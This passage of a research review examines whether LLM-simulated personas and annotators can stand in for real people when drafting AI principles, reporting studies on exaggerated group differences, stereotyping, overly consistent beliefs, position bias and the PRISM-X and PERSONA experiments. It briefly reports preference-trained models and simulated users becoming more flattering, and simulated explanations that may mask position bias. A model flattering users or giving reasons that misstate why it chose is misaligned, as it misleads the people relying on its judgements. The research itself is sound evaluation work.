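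The typical result was much milder. The median index for most combinations of model and prompt was between 0.03 and 0.14, and some of that may be due to sample size. The human figures come from the full surveys, whereas each model answered for only about 100 people per question. With 100 respondents in seven political categories, even random answers would make politics appear to explain about 6% of the variation. The researchers checked for the effects of survey weights, repeated respondents and multiple testing, but those checks would not remove this bias. The bias cannot explain the large gap for banks, but it makes the smaller differences hard to trust.

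A drafter who uses a persona panel to find out where groups disagree could write separate rules for groups that in fact agree, because the simulations exaggerate differences between groups. With single answers, the median gap between groups in Sonnet's simulations was 2.3 times the real one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated ones differed by 74.

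Within the Claude family, a more capable model did not help either, since Sonnet generally had a higher index than Haiku. Suchecki and Florès describe their synthetic respondents as behaving like a consistent rule applied to a few key cues. They recommend treating the answers as estimates of what people with a given profile think on average, not as substitutes for individual respondents.

### Beliefs that fit together too neatly

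Real people's opinions on different issues are only loosely connected. Someone who wants stricter gun laws is more likely to support legal abortion, but plenty of people hold one view without the other. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, tested whether personas' opinions are as loosely connected. They gave 28 language models demographic profiles and compared their answers to 52 attitude questions with those in the 2024 General Social Survey.

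One of Barrie and Cerina's measures was the share of variation in answers that a single underlying dimension explains. If everyone's answers followed from their position on one left–right scale, this share would be very high. Across the models, it was substantially higher for personas than for people. The personas also lacked some of the weaker patterns that cut across the main dimension, of the kind that would distinguish, say, a religious socialist from a secular one. Controlling for demographic traits weakened the links between beliefs far more among personas than among people. Much of the consistency in the personas' beliefs therefore comes from models treating beliefs as consequences of demographics.

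Correlations are also too strong among simulated people in the same subgroup, so demographics are not the whole explanation. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compares correlations within subgroups in real and synthetic data. The synthetic correlation was stronger in 98.2% of 738 comparisons, which are not independent. For pairs of opinion questions, the median correlation was 0.127 among people, 0.476 for Claude Opus 5 and between 0.64 and 0.70 for three open models. Opus 5 is a recent frontier model, so the problem is not limited to old or small ones.

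Some of the gap arises because people misread questions and click carelessly, which weakens correlations. If only 60% of the variation in each answer reflected a stable opinion, the correlation between the underlying opinions would be about 0.21 (0.127 / 0.6), still less than half the figure for Opus 5.

Excess correlation between answers makes combined rules look more popular than they are. If two questions each split respondents evenly, the correlations measured here imply that about 28% of people would answer yes to both, compared with 37% of Opus 5's personas.

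The paper's title points to a likely cause. A model that writes several answers in one continuous text can make each new answer fit the earlier ones. Some persona methods do this on purpose. Anamnesis, a platform built by Yu and colleagues, adds each answer to the text the model sees before the next question, so that a persona's beliefs stay consistent. But real respondents are often inconsistent, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends counting it as a failure when simulated data has a cleaner structure than human data. The same paper describes evidence on these relationships as thin and cites a study by Choi and colleagues (2026), in which simulated respondents exaggerated the link between believing misinformation and intending to share it.

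The links can also be between the wrong questions. Williams and colleagues calculated how the average answers of their ten groups moved together across questions, for people and for the model. The human and simulated patterns correlated at only 0.158, compared with 0.999 for two random halves of the human data and roughly zero for shuffled answers. Versions of the model fine-tuned on each group's Reddit posts matched the distribution of answers to each question better, but the correlation between the human and simulated patterns fell to 0.090.

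This evidence is weaker than that from the other two studies because it comes from one small model and ten overlapping groups. It tests whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, so it cannot show which views individual people hold together. Williams and colleagues suggest simulating whole respondents, with each answer depending on the previous ones, so that later work can compare individuals. That comparison would be more informative, but the shared context between answers may make the simulated beliefs too consistent.

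### Stereotyped minorities

A model can exaggerate differences between groups without stereotyping minorities. The clearest evidence of such stereotyping comes from text that models write freely. *A Tale of Two Identities* compares 1,512 personas generated by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with human-written responses. The models emphasized racial markers too often and used too much culturally coded language. All three models are now old, so the size of the problem may have changed.

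Amidei and colleagues found a cruder association when they changed the answers in their personality questionnaires to give every person the maximum score for psychoticism, a trait that the theory behind the questionnaire links to hostility and disregard for convention. The share of GPT-4o's personas that were LGBTQ+ rose from 30% to 94%, and the share that were non-binary from 29% to 89%. GPT-3.5's shares barely changed. There was no human sample with the altered scores, but a jump this large is hard to explain except as a stereotype.

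Fixed-answer surveys give less direct evidence. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, the average Wasserstein distance between the answers of personas and people was 0.233 for white Americans and 0.311 for everyone else. This gap partly reflects sampling noise, since two halves of the human sample also differed more for the second group (0.094 against 0.063). Wasserstein distance also doesn't distinguish stereotyped errors from other errors.

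The free-text results are more worrying for persona-written principles. A model asked to write a rule as a Black teacher might write about racial bias far more often than real Black teachers would, though none of these studies tested this directly. Even if each rule were reasonable, the panel would then misrepresent what those teachers most want from an AI system.

### Models that reproduce the human pattern of values

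The most favourable evidence comes from personas defined by values instead of demographics. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values, which arranges them in a circle with compatible values, such as tradition and conformity, next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. The researchers told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly valued one of the ten, and gave a short description of that value. Each model then completed a 40-item values questionnaire many times.

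To turn these personas into a population, the researchers had to decide how common each type should be. Human studies suggest that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. The best mixture represented these people with the same model given no value prompt, and the rest with value-prompted personas in their human proportions. The researchers then mapped the ten values for each simulated population, placing values closer together the more strongly they correlated, and compared the result with the human map. All seven models reproduced the circular arrangement of the values, and they scored 76.8 to 88.4 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match.

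This success shows that a model can reproduce the broad pattern of which values go together, but the task is easier than it looks. The prompts use Schwartz's own descriptions and the questionnaire measures the same ten values, so a model can do well by recognising different wordings of the same idea. The theory is also so well known that descriptions of the circle almost certainly appear in training data.

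Questions about behaviour are a better test because they go beyond the wording of the prompt. The researchers looked at how values were linked to behaviour in humans and in simulated respondents, then correlated the two patterns. The average correlation across models was 0.78 for a game about giving to charity, 0.73 for everyday behaviour and 0.64 for personality traits. It was lower for choosing which causes to support (0.45) and for general helpfulness (0.39). One small model did no better than chance on general helpfulness.

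These results do not contradict Barrie and Cerina's, because the scores do not measure exaggeration. Before comparing the maps, the researchers rescaled each one to fit the human map as closely as possible, which removes overall differences in size. The behaviour score also leaves out differences in overall strength. If three human correlations were −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the simulated ones were −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the two patterns would correlate perfectly even though the simulated links were four times too strong.

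The value map also gives little information about how many people hold each value. Weighting all ten types equally gave an average score of 79.4, compared with 82.8 for the best mixture, so a population with the wrong shares can score nearly as well as one with shares based on human data.

Yehudai and colleagues also replaced the description of a value with a completed questionnaire, from which the model had to infer the person's values. The average match on behaviour fell from 0.59 to 0.42. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the questionnaire, but Qwen3-235B fell from 0.56 to 0.17. A model had filled in the questionnaires, so questionnaires completed by real people might give different results. Still, some models evidently use recorded answers poorly even when these contain the relevant information, which matters for grounded personas.

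### Backstories

Personas can also be built from life stories instead of lists of traits. In Anthology, the original method, each story answers an open request such as "Tell me about yourself", and researchers match the stories to real survey respondents. Greedy matching gives every respondent the most similar story, even if someone else already has it. Another version uses each story at most once.

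The Anthology paper compares these personas with trait lists on three national Pew Research Center surveys. Wave 34 covered biomedical and food issues, Wave 92 politics, and Wave 99 AI and human enhancement. Yu and colleagues later repeated the test on Anamnesis with a smaller model and stories built from interview questions. The table gives average Wasserstein distances (lower is better) for the best trait list and for backstories with greedy matching. The last column gives the distance between two random halves of the human sample, which is about as close as a simulation could be expected to get.

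| Pew survey | Anthology, Llama 3 70B: traits → stories | Anamnesis, Llama 3.1 8B: traits → stories | Two halves of the human sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 34, biomedical and food issues | 0.238 → 0.227 | 0.235 → 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Wave 92, politics | 0.348 → 0.313 | 0.346 → 0.218 | 0.091 |
| Wave 99, AI and human enhancement | 0.296 → 0.288 | 0.180 → 0.139 | 0.081 |

The original gains were small, at 5%, 10% and 3%. The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 18% in matching answers and 27% in consistency, but in the results these figures compare careful matching of stories with random matching, not stories with trait lists. They also appear to divide the improvement by the better score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual for reductions, would give about 16% and 21%.

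With another model, Mixtral-8x22B, Anthology's naturally generated stories matched people less well than short demographic biographies did on the surveys about politics and AI. The claim that Anthology consistently beats other methods on every measure is therefore wrong by the paper's own numbers.

The Anamnesis results are much stronger. The distance fell by 37% on the first two surveys and 23% on the third, closing between two fifths and half of the gap between trait lists and the human benchmark. The interview-based stories may explain why a smaller model did better, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The surveys date from 2016 and 2021, so the models may also have seen the results in training, although that would help the trait lists too.

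Correlations between answers improved less reliably. In Anamnesis, even with the better of the two matching methods for each survey, the simulated correlations differed from the human ones by 2 to 3.4 times as much as two halves of the human sample differed from each other. On the AI survey, greedy matching came closest to the human answers on individual questions but reproduced the correlations less well than a simple biography did. Choosing a method by its average answers alone could therefore make the combinations of views less realistic.

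In the original Anthology test on biomedical and food issues, the personas also matched younger adults more closely than older ones. The distance was 0.200 for people aged 18 to 49 and 0.303 for those aged 65 and over. A constitution written by these personas might therefore reflect younger adults better, even if the panel had the right number of older personas.

Backstories help in Anthology, even though Li and colleagues found that letting a model write more of a profile moved its answers further from the truth. One likely reason is that Anthology uses models that have not been fine-tuned to act as assistants, because the researchers found the opinions of fine-tuned models heavily skewed, often towards liberal views. Anthology also has a model write the life story first, then looks for a matching respondent. When the researchers instead asked Llama to write a story for given demographics,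 the results were worse on all three surveys. With Mixtral, though, this reverse order worked better, so writing the story first is not always the better method.

*Synthia* (2025) tests backstories built from real social-media posts against Anthology's stories. The posts improved the match in eight combinations of models, but usually by only 0.01 to 0.05, and the links between answers got worse in three of the eight. Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, gave models verbatim interviews with respondents. They surveyed 996 Americans and compared their answers with those of increasingly detailed personas. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, they concluded that simulations suit exploratory work but cannot replace measurement. Prolific has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but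 most of the academic results are consistent with it.

Yu and colleagues also tested backstories on a matter of taste. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among captions for 49 *New Yorker* cartoons, once using personas with backstories and once using personas with short demographic descriptions. With backstories, an average of 59.8% of the personas' votes went to the caption that human voters preferred, up from 52.0% with demographic descriptions. This modest gain suggests that backstories affect more than political opinions, but the personas' majority vote still differed from the human preference in about four contests out of ten.

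### Personas evolved for diversity

The methods described so far are meant to make a panel resemble a population. In *Persona Generators* (2026), Davide Paglieri, Logan Cross and colleagues at Google instead tried to make personas that cover as many views as possible. Their method improves a program that writes personas, so that it can be reused for new subjects. *Simulating Diverse Human Cohorts* summarises the process.

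1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes 30 questionnaires on subjects such as health care and conspiracy theories. Each lists the attitudes on which people should differ, such as trust in institutions.
2. The program produces 25 personas for each questionnaire, and another model answers the questions as each persona.
3. Six measures score how widely the answers spread, including the average distance between personas and the share of possible responses they cover.
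4. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to revise code repeatedly, edits the program to raise these scores.
5. After 500 rounds, the researchers keep the version with the best average.

On new questionnaires, the resulting personas covered 82% of the possible responses. Nemotron Personas, a collection based on US demographic statistics, covered 76%, and personas generated from invented memories from childhood to adulthood covered 46%. The gain over Nemotron is fairly small, given that the researchers optimised their personas for diversity and Nemotron is designed to reflect the US population.

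A panel of personas can cover every view without giving each view its real share. In the earlier example of medical symptoms, people split 50/30/20 over principles A, B and C, whereas 25 personas spread as evenly as possible would split 36/32/32. The total variation distance from the real distribution is 14 percentage points for this panel and 20 for the homogenised 70/28/2 panel. Spreading the personas out can therefore also make the shares more accurate when a model tends to give everyone the same answer.

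*Persona Generators* makes this argument and supports it with real personality data. The evolved personas matched the human distribution more closely than the other methods tested, and 98% of them fell within the range of real people. But they were still far from an accurate sample. They covered only 62.9% of the human distribution, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence from it was 0.99 (0 would be a perfect match).

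The argument is also weaker for lopsided questions. If 90% of people supported A, 8% supported B and 2% supported C, a panel that unanimously chose A would be 10 points from the real distribution, while the evenly spread panel would be 54 points away. Opinion on many rules for AI systems is this lopsided. Nobody in PRISM rejected truthfulness, for example. A generator told to vary attitudes to truthfulness would have to invent opponents, and would then include about as many of them as supporters.

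An evolved panel is therefore more useful for identifying views than for estimating how many people hold them. Drafters could use it to find positions they have overlooked, then survey real people to learn how common those positions are. They could also weight the personas by the survey results, so that 25 evenly spread personas reflect a 50/30/20 split among real people. Weighting works only if at least one persona holds each view, so broad coverage helps. But it requires a survey of real people, and it would not correct a persona that misrepresents why people hold its view.

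### From fixed answers to written principles

Choosing a survey answer is easier than writing a principle because the researchers have already set the topic and the possible answers. If a survey asked whether AI systems should protect users' privacy, nearly all people and personas would probably agree. Yet only 30 of the 1,500 PRISM participants asked for privacy when they described in their own words how they wanted AI to behave. A persona panel could therefore match the survey results perfectly and still write far more rules about privacy than real people would.

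Anthology limits its findings to structured questionnaires and does not extend them to free-form responses. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that closed questions may miss misalignment that would appear in open-ended answers.

Even fixed-choice answers depend partly on how the prompt is presented. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the options on the American survey, 9.8% of Sonnet's predictions and 10.8% of Haiku's changed. Rerunning the same prompt changed 1.1% and 2.6%, respectively. Describing the same person in a sentence instead of a list changed about 9% of predictions. The wording of the request and of the persona could also affect written principles, although they have no options to reorder.

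The failures found in surveys probably carry over to writing to some extent. A model that gives every older conservative persona the same answer about banks is unlikely to give each one a different and realistic concern about AI. But the problem would be harder to see in free text, since a model can easily word one typical view in many ways.

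## Experiments that match simulated annotators with human ones

Surveys only indirectly test whether a persona can judge model answers as an annotator does, so some researchers give the same comparisons to people and language models playing people. The most informative of these experiments is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, the dataset of 1,500 people's statements and choices. *PRISM-X* brought back 530 of those people and had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each one.

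### The PRISM-X experiment

The participants returned in September 2025, nearly two years after their first session. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, and almost half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States. Each person talked to four models side by side, without knowing which was which, then ranked and rated them. They did this four times, once each on any topic they liked, something connected with their values, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing.

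All four were Llama models. The generic model had no extra training. The pooled model was trained further on the choices that all PRISM participants made in 2023. The personalised model was trained on the same choices and also learned a short numerical code for each participant from that person's own choices. The prompted model had no extra training, but its instructions described the participant. Some descriptions contained only demographics, while others added a profile that GPT-4o wrote from the person's statements and past conversations.

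For the simulation, GPT-4o received each participant's demographics, their description of their own values and their 2023 statement of how an AI system should behave. It had to rank the four models by personal preference, giving particular weight to that statement. The simulated annotator therefore had the person's real principles, which most persona methods have to invent.

The simulation had three versions. In the easiest, GPT-4o read the person's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the second, it held its own conversations on the assigned subject and then ranked the models. The third was the same as the second, except that GPT-4o began with the person's real opening message.

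### Accuracy for individuals

Kirk and colleagues compared the simulated and human rankings in 1,855 trials from 497 participants. One measure is how often the simulator named the person's favourite model. The other is Kendall's τ, which compares the order of each pair of models. Four models make six pairs, so for one trial:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6

A perfect match scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1 and random rankings average 0. As a benchmark, the researchers measured how well people agreed with themselves by turning each person's ratings into a ranking and comparing it with the ranking they gave in the same trial.

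| Source of the predicted ranking | Correct favourite | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, starting from the person's opening message | about 32% | about 0.1 |
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 |

In naming the favourite, the version that read the real conversations got about a third of the way from chance to people's self-consistency, and the version that held its own conversations got about a sixth of the way.

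Even these figures flatter the simulator, because some models were more popular than others. The odds in people's final rankings imply that the personalised model came first in about a third of trials. Someone who named it every time would therefore have been right about as often as GPT-4o was after holding its own conversations. If the same odds held for the lower places, giving everyone one fixed ranking would score a τ of about 0.22, which is as good as the version that read the real conversations. That version still did better at naming favourites, so it picked up something about individuals, but not much. (The fixed ranking does have one unfair advantage, since nobody could know it without the human results.)

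The human benchmark is generous in a different way, because people gave their ratings and rankings in the same sitting, probably with the same impressions in mind. If they had ranked the conversations again a week later, they would probably have agreed with themselves less often, and the gap would have been smaller.

The age of the statements may explain some of the errors. When the researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, but 47% edited it when given the chance. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, although participants who made them changed 121 characters on average, a fair amount in statements averaging about 40 words. Some edits softened a rule with an exception or made it depend on the situation.

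Another possible explanation is that a general principle doesn't settle most comparisons. Someone who asks for truthful, friendly answers may see four that are all truthful and friendly, and prefer one for reasons they never wrote down. The results can't separate this problem from GPT-4o's limitations. Either way, a person's real principles were not enough for GPT-4o to reproduce that person's choices, and invented principles are unlikely to work better.

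### Correct rankings of models from incorrect judgements

The simulator did much better across all participants. Estimates of each model's overall popularity from the human and simulated rankings correlated at 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the version of the simulation. Only the version that held its own conversations reproduced the exact human order, with the personalised model first, then the pooled, generic and prompted models. The version that read real conversations swapped the top two, and the version with real opening messages swapped the bottom two.

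A high correlation across only four models is easy to achieve. Still, simulated annotators can match people's overall judgments of the models while mispredicting individuals, because errors about individuals cancel out as long as they don't systematically favour one model. For example, a panel that drew its answers at random in the right proportions would match the overall judgments but get many individuals wrong.

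The simulator's strongest bias, a preference for the first model listed in its prompt, did cancel out in this way. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of trials and the last one best in only 7.2%. When it read human conversations, it did so in 33.8% and 15.0% of trials. The researchers had instructed it in the prompt not to let the order affect its ranking. People chose each position close to the expected 25% of the time, with a slight preference for the last (28.6%). Because the researchers shuffled the order in every trial, each model benefited equally from being first. The bias therefore did little harm to the overall ranking, but it made many individual judgements close to arbitrary.

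GPT-4o also shared the participants' general preference for longer, more specific and more flattering responses, to a similar degree. First replies from the pooled and personalised models each averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. Ranking the models by length alone would therefore reproduce the human order, except that the pooled and personalised models would tie for first.

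A simulated panel can thus help a developer choose between models that differ in ways most people notice, but it is much less useful for finding out who would object to the chosen model. A vote by personas on draft principles would have the same weakness, since the totals might look plausible even if the personas on each side didn't match the people who would take that side.

### What simulated users talk about

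Writing a principle requires a persona to come up with its own ideas, as starting a conversation does, whereas ranking finished conversations doesn't. When GPT-4o had to start the conversation, it chose different subjects from the people it was playing. Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening messages by topic. The groups dominated by simulated users were about familiar policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work–life balance. Some groups contained only human messages, including ones on abortion, Israel and Palestine, and immigration to the UK. Others concerned events after GPT-4o's training data ended, such as the assassination of Charlie Kirk.

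A newer model would be trained on data about more recent events, but it might still avoid sensitive subjects. This avoidance is particularly relevant to constitutions, because models most need guidance on the subjects people disagree about most. Personas that avoid discussing abortion, for example, are unlikely to propose a rule on how to discuss it.

The simulated users were also far more alike than the human ones. The researchers converted each user's messages into numerical vectors and measured the distance between every pair of users on the same assignment. They compared the human and simulated distances with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The statistic was above 0.90 for all four assignments. The difference was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most and the simulated ones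 remained tightly clustered.

Some of this may come from the low temperature setting. GPT-4o ran at 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely words nearly every time. A higher temperature would have varied the wording, but it might not have produced the concerns of 530 different people.

Simulated users also behaved differently from people once the conversation had started. GPT-5.4 scored both groups' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits. Simulated users averaged 3.41 for flattering or agreeing with the assistant, compared with 1.18 for people, and 4.43 for treating it as a social companion, compared with 2.22 for people. They averaged 2.27 for naturalness, compared with 7.28 for people, but GPT-5.4's repeated scores for the naturalness of simulated users' messages were less consistent than its other scores.

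These habits changed the models' replies, which were more flattering, more specific and much more opinionated with simulated users than with real ones. When a human user became more flattering, the model tended to become more flattering in its next reply, but when a simulated user did so, the model became slightly less flattering. Preference data from simulated conversations may therefore contain realistic-looking judgements of exchanges that real users would rarely have.

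Kirk and colleagues call their simulation method common but fairly naive, and do not claim that it shows the limit of what simulators can do. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer methods train simulators specifically to imitate users. The results are strong evidence against assuming that a general-purpose model given a person's profile will judge like that person, but weaker evidence about simulators trained on human behaviour.

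### Pooled and personalised training

The human half of PRISM-X tests how much people lose when a model learns from everyone's preferences together instead of from their own, which matters for any shared constitution. The loss was small. On a 100-point scale, people rated the pooled model an average of 4.33 points higher than the generic model and the personalised model 5.78 points higher, so pooled training provided about three quarters of the benefit of personalisation. The 1.46-point difference between the pooled and personalised models was statistically significant, but the difference in how often people ranked each one first was not.

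Training on people who want contradictory things did not produce a model that suited nobody here. This is encouraging for the idea that one set of rules could serve a varied population reasonably well, but there are several reasons to treat the result with caution.

The pooled model could still treat people differently. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences also ask different questions, so the model could learn which style suits which kind of question. A constitution could do something similar with rules that apply only in certain contexts, but a short list of unconditional principles could not.

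People's shared preferences were also partly about style. With length held constant, the pooled model had no measurable advantage over the generic one in people's choice of first reply, although its ratings after the full conversation were still 2.54 points higher. Training on preferences also made the models more flattering and more inclined to act as companions, and people rewarded both traits. Few people would ask for flattery in a constitution, and PRISM participants had disagreed in their written statements about whether an AI system should seem human. A model can therefore be popular with a varied group without following the principles its members wrote.

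Averages can also hide a minority with a serious complaint. A mean difference of 1.46 points could come from a slight preference in nearly everyone or a strong preference in a few people. The personalised model also had little data to learn from, because the original dataset contains only about five conversations per person. The gap might widen with more data.

The prompted model did worst, even though its instructions described the user. People chose its first reply in 17.7% of trials, compared with 22.0% for the generic model, largely because its replies were shorter. Kirk and colleagues caution that prompting probably works better with stronger models. Still, a written description of a person did not by itself make these models more useful to that person.

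### The PERSONA testbed

PRISM-X simulated real people. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of 1,586 personas and 317,200 pairs of answers, in which no human annotator chose any of the preferred answers. Developers can use it to test whether a model adapts to different users.

Each persona starts from an individual record in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, so attributes such as age, income and occupation appear in realistic combinations. The researchers added personality scores based on published statistics, and quirks and mannerisms from a list they wrote themselves. GPT-4 filled in open-ended details and removed about 8.5% of profiles as inconsistent. One example persona is a ten-year-old girl in third grade who hums when she concentrates and is "Too young to have political views".

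The questions come from PRISM, which GPT-4 filtered to keep 3,868 controversial ones. For each pair, GPT-4 first answered a question without seeing a profile, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The dataset assumes that the persona prefers the rewritten answer and records it as the preferred one. When a model played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time, but this mostly shows that a model can recognise which answer was tailored to a profile.

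The rewriting instructions also gave all 1,586 personas a preference for short answers. They stated that the persona would "hate" a long suggestion and required the new answer to be shorter than the original, presumably to stop length from giving away the preferred answer or dominating the data. But real participants in PRISM-X typically preferred longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply increased the odds that people would choose it by 57%.

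To check the testbed against humans, the researchers recruited 80 people and assigned each of them one of 20 personas, with four people per persona. Each person answered ten questions as their persona, and the researchers compared each group's majority choice with the choices of language models playing the same persona. For GPT-4, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The paper is inconsistent about how the other models compared, so it provides no clear ranking of them.

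This check showed that people and models interpret a profile in similar ways. Participants had to answer as the persona would, "not based on your personal preferences", so it did not test whether a real person with that profile would make the same choice. People and models could agree because they share an inaccurate stereotype of, say, retired Filipino Democrats.

PRISM-X gives some idea of how much difference this makes. When GPT-4o read people's real conversations, its agreement with their favourites was about 0.2, after correcting for the 25% chance of guessing correctly. This is much lower than the PERSONA figure, and it comes from the experiment that asked people what they themselves preferred. The tasks are not equivalent, though, since PERSONA offered two answers, one of them tailored, while PRISM-X offered four models and no obvious clue.

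### Whether personas add different judgements

Personas might make a panel's judgements more varied even if they misjudge individuals. Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) tested this in *Personas with Attitudes* by having two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B, label 571 social-media posts as toxic or not. Each model labelled the posts 1,000 times with different personas from PersonaHub and 1,000 times with none. They scored every run by how well it matched the majority label from six human annotators.

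The scores varied much more with personas than without. When the researchers repeated the task 30 times with selected personas, those that had scored high or low did so again, so the personas had a consistent effect, larger than the model's random variation. But a wide range of scores does not necessarily mean a realistic range of opinions. A persona might disagree with the majority because it reflects a real minority view, or because an irrelevant description made the model worse at the task.

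Many of the persona descriptions were about jobs or hobbies, such as a project manager who doubts the value of a particular software technique. To test traits with known effects on human annotators, Fröhling and colleagues added the word "black" or "conservative" to neutral personas. The average ratings barely changed. On posts containing anti-Black content, Qwen's Black personas gave an average toxicity rating of 4.69 out of 5, and its conservative personas gave 4.61. Mistral's Black personas averaged 4.51 and its conservative ones 4.58, the reverse of the order expected from human studies.

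Individual posts could show much larger differences. For one greeting that used a racial slur in its reclaimed sense, Qwen's Black personas rated the toxicity 2.31 points lower than its conservative personas did. Human annotators disagree in the same direction, which shows that a label can bring out relevant knowledge in a model. But this kind of example is well known, and a model could get it right with a simple rule about how each group reacts.

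Larger panels did not get closer to the human majority. Fröhling and colleagues combined the labels of up to 100 personas by majority vote, and the results settled down after about 25 to 50 without improving. In a crowd of people who make unrelated mistakes, adding members helps because the mistakes cancel out. Shared mistakes remain however large the crowd becomes. If any two of n annotators have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of a smaller number of independent annotators:

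effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between personas is 0.2, 100 personas are equivalent to about 4.8 independent annotators, and 1,000 are equivalent to about 5.0. The 0.2 is only an illustration, but a constitution with "a thousand contributors" may similarly have very few independent ones if one model played them all.

Some evidence suggests that the model matters more than the persona. In *Personas with Attitudes*, the personas closest to the human majority tended to be open and advice-seeking for Mistral but critical and sceptical for Qwen, so similar traits had nearly opposite effects in the two models. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that agreement between simulated annotators was more strongly associated with the underlying model than with the expert persona. They therefore used models from different companies to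 get varied judgements for their main study.

The researchers describe this finding as preliminary, and it concerns expert personas that labelled teaching strategies in tutoring sessions. Personas may have more influence on questions of value, which less often have a correct answer for models to converge on. But anyone running a persona panel should at least use several models and report whether the results group by persona or by model. Using several models would make the results depend less on any one model's biases, though models from different companies can share biases.

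### Choices that are too evenly spread

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that simulated people vary too little. The researchers collected 29 real tests in which 2,073 people chose between designs for websites, apps and other products, then had GPT-4.1 simulate the same participants. In 78 tasks, the model's most popular design matched the human favourite 53% of the time. A newer model, GPT-5.2, reached 65%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, the research platform that supplied the data, so they have some commercial interest in the limits of simulation.

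The simulated choices were more evenly spread than the human ones. The researchers measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if everyone picks the same option and 1 if all options are equally popular:

normalised entropy = −Σ p(y) × log p(y) / log k

Here p(y) is the share that chose option y, and k is the number of options. The average was 0.86 for people and 0.93 for the simulation. With two designs, these averages correspond to splits of about 72/28 and 65/35. So human choices often favoured one option more clearly than simulated choices did.

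The prompt probably explains much of the apparent contradiction. In the main condition, GPT-4.1 received a description of the whole audience and produced answers for 20 of its members at a time. A request for 20 answers implies that they should differ, so a model may vary them even if most real people would agree. A model that plays one person at a time has no access to the other answers and may give the most typical response every time. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found a related difference in surveys, where models estimated the share of a population giving each answer much better than they reproduced those shares by simulating people one at a time.

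The two findings also measure different things. Entropy describes the spread of answers to one question, regardless of who gave which answer. A model that cannot tell which design people would like could get a high entropy by guessing. Position bias can also raise entropy, because a simulator that always favours the first option will appear to have varied preferences if the order keeps changing. Neither kind of spread reflects differences between people. The homogenisation in PRISM-X, by contrast, appeared in what simulated users chose to write, with no list of options to prompt variation.

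The simulated participants did not always vary more than people. In some of the design tasks, they all chose the same option while people were evenly divided. A persona panel can therefore vary too much on one question and too little on another, and adjusting it to produce more disagreement everywhere would make some of its answers worse. We can only tell which correction a question needs by asking some people.

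### Written reasons

An annotator's explanation of a choice is closer to a principle than the choice itself, because in it the annotator says what they think is important. Few matched experiments compare such explanations. In PERSONA's human check, participants had to justify every choice and could earn a bonus for good reasoning, but the paper does not analyse what they wrote. They were also explaining a persona's preferences instead of their own. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o had to write six to eight sentences explaining each ranking, while people gave rankings, ratings and hypothetical bids for a subscription.

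The design tests are more useful here because many asked follow-up questions, such as why participants had chosen a design. Kuric and colleagues found that the simulated justifications lacked the depth and nuance of the human ones. The simulated justifications were long and too positive about the designs, and they focused on generic properties or specific visual elements. Principles drawn from them would probably sound sensible but reveal little about how individuals differ.

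A simulated reason may also have little to do with the choice it explains. When GPT-4o held its own conversations in PRISM-X, it picked the first model in the list about 20 percentage points more often than it should have. It still had to explain each of those choices in terms of the person's preferences. An explanation that praised the model's warmth or clarity would have hidden the fact that its position helped it win. Methods that turn annotators' reasons into principles assume that the reasons are at least roughly sincere reports, and that assumption is much less safe for simulated annotators. (People also misreport their motives, but position had only a slight effect on their choices in this experiment.)

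Simulated users in PRISM-X also tended to repeat their profiles. They averaged 3.62 on a ten-point scale for restating demographic details and stated preferences, while people averaged 1.36. The privacy rule that Denise, the invented bus driver, proposed may be another example, since it adds almost nothing to her profile. A real woman in her position might care more about whether the assistant wastes her time.

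People's explanations for their labels can improve written rules. In a study of tutoring sessions, He and colleagues had six language models label 6,595 remarks using an early set of instructions, and used the cases where the models disagreed to find unclear rules. Experts then labelled some of these cases and explained their decisions, and a model used the labels and explanations to revise the instructions. Models that followed the revised instructions matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that experts had developed over six months of meetings. When experts instead answered general questions about the rules without seeing the cases, agreement reached 60.5% at best.

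Labelling teaching strategies is a narrower task than deciding how an AI system should behave, and the experts were working towards agreed labels. But the same division of labour could work for a constitution. Simulated annotators could search many model answers for cases where the rules are unclear, and real people could decide those cases and explain why.

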